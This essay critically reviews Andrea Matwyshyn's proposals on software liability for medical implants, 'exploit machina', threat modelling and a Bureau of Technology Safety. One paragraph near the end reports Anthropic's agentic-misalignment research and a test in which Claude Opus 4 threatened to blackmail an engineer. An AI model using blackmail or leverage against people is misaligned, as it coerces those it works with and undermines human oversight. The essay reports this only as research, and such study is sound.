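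Matwyshyn objected to how courts treat consent before her work on implants. In *Technoconsen(t)sus* (2007), she reviewed the leading cases on digital agreements and concluded that courts cared mainly about how visible the terms were. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court enforced terms that appeared on screen every time the buyer ran the program. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2001), the court refused to enforce terms that were linked near the bottom of a web page. On her reading, neither result depended on whether users understood what they had supposedly accepted.

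She proposed a "reasonable digital consumer" standard, based on tests with real people. Many companies already test whether customers can install and use a program, and they would add questions about whether the same people could find and understand the agreement. If a user later challenged the agreement as unconscionable, it would be enforceable only to the extent that the company could show that a reasonable digital consumer could meaningfully understand its terms and presentation. She borrowed the method from trademark law, where experts test whether consumers confuse one brand with another.

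This standard would discourage unreadable contracts, but patients may understand a term and still be unable to refuse it. A term that bars patients from suing if the software injures them can be easy to understand, and a patient who needs the implant will probably accept it anyway.

Matwyshyn's 2019 proposals go further. Courts would apply existing rules against contracts made under duress or undue influence more often, and would examine whether the terms are fair as well as how the company presented them. States would require more disclosure at the point of purchase, put implied warranties of security and privacy into every EULA, and make some forms of compensation impossible to waive. The last measure would help the patient most, because it does not depend on what the patient understood when clicking "yes". But she does not specify which claims should have this protection.

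### When a company stops supporting a device

A company can also put users at risk by abandoning a device. Matwyshyn uses the term "obsolescence through adhesion" for the use of technical control and standard-form contracts to force users off a product they have bought. Her main example is Revolv, which sold a hub for controlling lights, alarms and doors in the home. Nest, another maker of home devices, bought Revolv in 2014. Two years later, Revolv announced that it would shut down the service, which meant that customers' hubs would stop working.

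She then imagines a company making the same decision about contact lenses that a doctor has injected into someone's eyes. The company announces that it will no longer supply security updates for the lens software, as the EULA allows. The user can pay for surgery to remove the lenses, keep them and risk a malfunction or an attack, or buy newer lenses and go through another procedure. All three options involve physical risk. Something similar has since happened to patients with retinal implants.

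Tort law may not help the user in time, because the company has withdrawn a service and nobody has suffered an injury yet. The contract may not help either if it lets the company end the service whenever it likes. The court in *ProCD* relied partly on the buyer's opportunity to return the software after seeing the terms. Matwyshyn points out that courts have not worked out what returning defective software would mean when it is inside someone's body.

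### The case for enforcing disclaimers

One good reason to let companies limit their liability is price. ProCD sold a telephone database and could charge consumers less than businesses because its licence banned commercial use of the cheaper version. The court treated the licence terms as part of the product and trusted competition between sellers to protect buyers. By the same reasoning, a company that accepts less liability can charge less, and customers who want more protection can pay for it.

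Freedom of contract is another reason to enforce these disclaimers. The legal scholar Richard Epstein would let courts refuse to enforce an agreement because of fraud, duress or undue influence, but not simply because they think its terms are unfair. Matwyshyn rejects this limit, but it has some merit for experimental implants. She describes a patient with Lou Gehrig's disease who used a brain implant to type messages. Someone in that position might reasonably accept the risk of an uncompensated injury in exchange for another way to communicate. If the law forbids such an agreement, a small company may decide not to offer the device.

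Matwyshyn's best answer on price is that buyers cannot compare two implants properly if neither company says how long it will supply updates. A buyer might reject a device on learning that it would last five years less than a rival at the same price, but companies usually do not disclose this. Competition can do little to improve terms that buyers cannot see or predict.

Bargaining power also varies greatly between patients. In 2007 Dick Cheney, then vice president, had his doctor disable the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator because he feared that someone would use it to kill him. Most patients do not know enough about a device's weaknesses to ask for such a change, and few could insist on it. A patient's consent to the EULA also does not bind other people or organizations. For example, criminals could use thousands of insecure implants to attack the network of a hospital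 that never agreed to it.

She is less convincing on innovation. She argues that people will lose trust in technology if code keeps injuring them and the law does not protect them, which would eventually hurt the companies too. Her evidence is a survey in which growing numbers of people doubted that the Internet had been mostly good for society. That is weak evidence that liability would make patients more willing to accept an implant. A legislature could meet part of the objection by letting companies disclaim the unknown risks of an experimental device, but not flaws they knew about and concealed. This would also fit her emphasis on fault.

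### Finding out what went wrong

A patient with a valid claim still has to prove that the code caused the injury, and the manufacturer usually controls the code. Matwyshyn wants the FDA to allow a device onto the market only if an independent examiner can analyze it after an incident. The agency, the patient or a dead patient's family could commission the analysis. Manufacturers and insurers could not use intellectual property or contract rights to block it. The rule would cover devices that use the shortened 510(k) process as well as those with full approval.

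The copyright exemption she helped win in 2015 does not fully solve this problem, because it excludes devices that are attached to a patient and in use. Before the exemption, security researcher Jay Radcliffe told the Copyright Office that fear of copyright law had left as much as 40 percent of the code in medical devices untested by security experts. A right to examine the device would help show that it was defective and how it failed, but evidence of what the company knew is more likely to be in internal emails and test reports.

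Her other proposal, a duty of "security parity", would give the examiner a baseline for comparison. A manufacturer that uses the 510(k) process would give an implied warranty that the new device, including all its code, is as safe and secure as the manufacturer's earlier ones and introduces no new risks. If an examiner found that a new insulin pump accepted commands from strangers and the old one did not, the patient would have strong evidence of a breach. The Therac-25 would probably have failed the same test, because its designers had removed protections that an earlier machine had.

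The weakness of the test is that it depends on the quality of the older device. If both pumps have the same permanent password, the new one is no less secure, and the manufacturer has kept its promise. Matwyshyn would also make companies publicly disclose their code audits and software components in searchable form, which could expose a flaw that passes from one model to the next. But she proposes to create the parity duty through FDA guidance, which does not normally bind companies or courts. Patients could rely on the duty with more confidence if Congress or the FDA made it binding and stated that patients could sue for a breach.

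## AI, knowing misconduct and a new regulator

Internal emails and test reports matter most when a company knew about a danger and sold the product anyway. Matwyshyn's (2026) argument about AI in *Exploit Machina* centres on that kind of knowledge. She uses "exploit machina" for situations where broken technology and broken governance combine to harm the public, potentially irreparably. Governance is broken when the people in charge know about a flaw and hide it, ignore it or profit from it.

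Matwyshyn argues that people who trust a device with their safety assume that it has no serious flaws and that its makers mean them no harm. If the company is merely careless, only the first assumption is wrong. In exploit machina, both are wrong, and the company knows this but the user does not. Her 2010 article described the same information imbalance, but here the company deliberately takes advantage of it.

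### Companies as insiders

In computer security, an insider attack comes from someone who already has authorised access, such as an employee who copies the customer database. Matwyshyn thinks companies that exploit their own flawed products are like insiders, because their customers have already given them access to their homes, finances or bodies.

She sorts the cases by the three things security engineers try to protect. The first is confidentiality. Patients who use CPAP machines to breathe during sleep found that the machines were sending out reports about them, which were sometimes wrong, and that insurers treated these as grounds to refuse payment. The second is integrity, meaning that information is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. Researchers have known for decades that skin pigmentation can distort the readings of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, yet the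 problem remains largely uncorrected. The third is availability. Boeing's 737 MAX relied on a single sensor to keep its flight software from pushing the plane towards the ground. Boeing allegedly knew of the risk, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The comparison to insider threats explains why patients in these stories talk about betrayal, but it is loose. The federal definition Matwyshyn quotes covers harm to the insider's own organisation, including accidental harm. In her cases, the insiders often run the organisation and the victims are outside it. Their conduct is closer to fraud or breach of trust, which are already legal categories.

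Matwyshyn opens with the example of Barbara, who was standing at the top of a staircase when her artificial vision failed. She had a retinal implant made by Second Sight, which discontinued support for it. Patients like her can have the defunct implant surgically removed or leave it in their eyes, where it may complicate other medical procedures. The company told investors that the market for the implant was too small and that it was putting all its resources into a brain implant called Orion. In 2021 it raised millions of dollars from the public. Matwyshyn had used a nearly identical hypothetical in 2019, involving injected contact lenses, to illustrate obsolescence through adhesion.

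Second Sight fits the definition in that its device failed and its managers knew that people still depended on it. It is a weaker example of misconduct, because Matwyshyn cites no finding that the company broke the law, and a firm with few customers may be unable to support an old device forever. The main failure may be that nobody required the company to set aside money for support before the first operation.

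Volkswagen undoubtedly knew what it was doing when it wrote software to make its diesel cars appear to meet emissions standards when regulators tested them. American authorities traced the software to about 590,000 vehicles from the model years 2009 to 2016. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees. The software wasn't broken in the ordinary sense, since it did exactly what its developers wanted. The case counts against Matwyshyn's claim that existing law is inadequate, because prosecutors and the Environmental Protection Agency had the powers they needed once they discovered the fraud. Second Sight's patients had no comparable agency acting for them, so their case better supports creating a new regulator, even though the wrongdoing is much harder to prove.

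### How much evidence makes a product safe

Matwyshyn defines the key term "unsafe" in a footnote. A technology is unsafe if its maker lacks enough technical and organisational evidence to reasonably believe that it will not cause irreparable harm. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, or may affect infrastructure or national security. The maker must consider how it designs, operates and maintains the product, where people will use it, and current safety knowledge.

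Under this definition, a product can be unsafe before it hurts anyone. A company that has never tested its implant cannot defend itself by saying that it knows of no problem, because the lack of testing is itself a fault. The definition is also broader than exploit machina, which requires a knowing choice. If the maker rushed out the architect's update untested, and her loss counts as irreparable, the update was probably unsafe. It would become exploit machina only if the maker learned that the update was deleting files and kept distributing it.

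To judge responsibility, she proposes three tests, which she abbreviates as CHI:

- **Context and control.** How sensitive is the setting, and who controls the design, operation and maintenance of the technology?
- **Harm.** How severe could the damage be wherever people use the product, including places its maker did not have in mind?
- **Intent and knowledge.** What did the people responsible intend, and what did they know?

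She relies on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) for her argument about control. Teenagers died in a car crash while using Snapchat, and their parents sued, claiming that a filter linked to speed had encouraged dangerous driving. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap had designed the filter itself, and its duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with publishing users' posts. She also cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the court said that an entire industry may lag behind in adopting available safety devices. This is a useful addition to her 2010 duty to inspect, which relied on industry norms, because those norms may be poor in a young industry.

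Matwyshyn is too confident when she writes that plaintiffs will probably overcome defences based on Section 230 and the First Amendment if a company knew or should have known of a danger. Her other main authority is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), brought by the mother of a child who died attempting a viral challenge. The Third Circuit held that Section 230 does not protect a platform's own expression, and it treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own expression. But TikTok can use that reasoning to argue that the First Amendment protects its recommendations. Both rulings also came before trial, so neither court decided whether the defendant was liable.

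### Planning for a dishonest chief executive

Security teams use threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how, and with what result. Matwyshyn complains that the leading methods focus on outside threats and barely cover the possibility that the company's own leaders might be the danger. She proposes adding a broader review called TROL, for technology, regularity, organisation and legal.

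The technology part uses existing methods to assess whether the product and the company's systems are secure. In the regularity part, the company checks, from the public's point of view, whether it responds consistently to reported faults and whether the product works reliably in the places where people will predictably use it. In the organisation part, it plans what to do if a trusted insider, even the chief executive, turns against its interests. The legal part covers the harm that the company's business model could do to customers, employees and everyone else, including through products it has announced but not released.

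Throughout the review, the company must have substantiation, meaning evidence that the technology works safely, and a business model and governance suitable for the intended use. For example, a company that abandons its products every three years is suitable to sell a sleep tracker but not a pacemaker, even if both use equally good sensors.

The review would also produce records that injured people could obtain in a lawsuit, which appeals to plaintiffs but gives companies a reason to write as little as possible. Matwyshyn (2024), in *It’s Morning Again in Pennsylvania*, had already suggested a partial remedy. She proposed that if an organisation fails to carry out and accurately document its threat modelling, the law should presume that it did not take due care unless it proves otherwise. The architect could use that presumption to show carelessness, though she would still face the economic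 loss rule.

### An AI headband in the classroom

One AI device in Matwyshyn's article is a headband that senses brain activity and scores a pupil's attention. Schools in China have used such headbands, which drew some public anger, and several American classrooms have tried them. Adults wear similar products to help them meditate or sleep.

The context is highly sensitive for a consumer product, because the wearers are children who may not be free to take the headband off. The company controls the sensors, the scoring and perhaps the data, while the school decides what to do with the scores. Matwyshyn fears that teachers will trust the machine and expect less of pupils who score badly. Some of those pupils may be the most imaginative in the class, since research suggests that daydreaming can help with creative thought and problem solving. If the scores end up in a permanent record, they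 could follow a child into adulthood.

To pass a TROL review, the company would first need evidence that the headband measures attention in children, not just a brain signal that often accompanies attention. A study of meditating adults would not be enough. The company would also need a way for parents to challenge a score and someone with the authority to halt sales if the scores proved unreliable. It would have to say whether its business depends on selling the data. Matwyshyn expects the makers to argue that federal medical and educational privacy laws do not apply to them.

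Even a company with perfect evidence that its headband is accurate might fail on suitability, because Matwyshyn doubts that schools should want constant attention from every pupil. This is a reasonable view about education, but awkward for a safety regulator to enforce. The charge of exploit machina is even harder to establish. A company that honestly believes its headband works has acted badly by selling schools an unproven product, but it has not knowingly exploited anyone.

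### Harm without a knowing wrongdoer

Matwyshyn uses "AI safety" in what she calls its traditional legal sense, to mean the safety of AI systems in use today. She rejects what she regards as the dominant policy story, in which AI safety is a hypothetical future problem of machines overpowering humanity. For her, the problem is organisations that knowingly or intentionally inflict irreparable harm now. The advantage of this approach is that courts know how to ask what a company's officers knew and when. Talk of future catastrophe can also distract from people whom flawed systems have already hurt.

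But much of the harm from AI involves no knowing wrongdoer, at least at first. Michigan used a poorly tested system, with no human supervision, to detect unemployment fraud. Its error rate was as high as 93 percent, and it led to false accusations against more than 40,000 people. Matwyshyn counts this as exploit machina. That label may well fit the officials who ignored complaints, but the first family falsely accused was harmed just as badly, when no official yet knew about the errors.

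An example in Matwyshyn's footnotes doesn't fit her division between present misconduct and imagined machine supremacy. She cites *Agentic Misalignment*, research that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025 on whether language models could become insider threats, and a news report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to blackmail an engineer. The threat occurred in a test, but if a model did the same in an office, the insider who harmed the victim would be the software, and its makers might have neither wanted nor expected the threat. Researchers call this misalignment, and they look for it in models that the public can already use.

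Her framework can partly address this. If a test reveals dangerous behaviour and the company releases the model without fixing it, the company has made a knowing choice. A standard based on knowledge alone would reward companies for not testing, but her definition of "unsafe" counts missing evidence against them. The framework does not resolve the case of a company that tests carefully and still misses a danger. A rule based on fault would usually leave the victim to bear that loss.

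Treating AI as a product, as the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey advocates, would shift attention from the company's state of mind to the product's design. Lawsuits over chatbots are testing that idea. After *Garcia*, at least four more suits accused Character.AI and Google of designing a chatbot platform that manipulated young users or exposed them to violent or sexual material. By January 2026 the companies were preparing to settle all five, which may help the families but would leave other courts without a verdict to guide them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's death, the company raised a EULA defence, arguing that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. Matwyshyn also points out a problem of proof: unless the company has archived the version of the chatbot that the victim used, nobody may be able to reproduce what it did.

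The European Union has gone further than American courts. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. It also covers destroyed data, but not data used for professional purposes, so a European architect couldn't recover the value of her drawings under the directive.

### The Bureau of Technology Safety

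Matwyshyn's best argument for a regulator is that private plaintiffs can often sue only after they have been harmed, and money cannot reverse an injury such as the loss of sight. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), patients whose data had leaked asked a court to make the pharmacy improve its security, but the First Circuit held that they had no standing to seek such an order. Companies also play what her 2024 essay called "enforcement roulette", betting that an underfunded agency will choose another target.

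She therefore asks Congress to create a regulator of last resort, the Bureau of Technology Safety. A single director would run its three divisions. The enforcement division could impose civil and criminal fines, refer cases elsewhere and seek injunctions. The policy division would write rules, track emerging dangers across government and receive whistleblower reports. The research division would lend technical experts to other agencies and run pilot projects with the states.

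The bureau would have authority over three groups. The first is organisations, including charities, whose operations put the public at risk and that have at least $26.8 million in assets or annual sales, including the value of their data. The second is federal contractors. The third is anyone who sells to the public across state lines and whose product poses an immediate risk. The word "immediate" is new since 2024 and gives small developers some protection. It is unclear whether any of the three groups would include a state agency such as Michigan's.

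Other scholars have proposed narrower bodies. Ryan Calo suggested a federal commission for robots in 2014, and Matthew Scherer proposed an agency to certify AI programs as safe in 2016. Matwyshyn's bureau would cover all technology, so it could act without first deciding whether a faulty product was AI. The drawback is an enormous remit. She wants the bureau to fill gaps between existing agencies without changing their powers or preempting enforcement by the states. She also does not want safe harbors of the kind that Dempsey and the Biden administration favoured. She says the bureau's limited authority makes them unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with the list of organisations it would regulate.

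The 2024 essay also proposes rapid-response teams for hospitals hit by ransomware, which is software that locks up computers until the victim pays. This proposal is more modest and could start sooner. One team would stabilise the hospital, another would repair its systems, and a third would help its staff take over. She modelled the teams on the officials who step in when a bank fails.

In support of the bureau, she argues that disasters have repeatedly led to agencies that restored trust. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, followed deadly smog and burning rivers. But a new agency can be as weak as the ones whose gaps it is meant to fill. Her list also includes the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was created after the savings and loan collapse of the 1980s. Congress abolished it after several large lenders it supervised failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

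### Building an agency the Supreme Court will accept

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to act, and Matwyshyn presents the bureau partly as a response. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Axon* (2023), it let companies take constitutional challenges to an agency's structure straight to a federal district court. She expects existing agencies to spend years defending their authority over technology and thinks a new statute could give the bureau clear powers from the start. Congress would have to write that statute precisely, because a judge would decide what "unsafe" means without deferring to the bureau, and her own definition leaves much open to dispute.

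*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) is a more specific obstacle. The Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, because fraud resembles claims that juries have long heard. It distinguished workplace safety rules, which created duties that did not exist in older law. Matwyshyn therefore models the bureau on the workplace safety system, where one agency enforces the rules and a separate commission hears disputes. This should work for a rule that requires companies to test implants before selling them. It would work much less well for deliberate deception, which is central to exploit machina and is also the conduct most likely to entitle a company to a jury. The bureau could still bring those cases in court, but more slowly than she hopes.

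She borrows the idea of a single director from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that let the president remove that agency's director only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. One of her footnotes acknowledges this, but another cites the case as having upheld the agency's structure. The Court upheld the agency's funding in 2024, which helps her plan to pay for her proposed bureau without relying on taxpayers after an initial grant. But a president who disliked an investigation into a favoured contractor could dismiss the director the same day. A commission with several members might be slower to capture, but the bureau would lose some of its speed, which is her main reason for proposing it.
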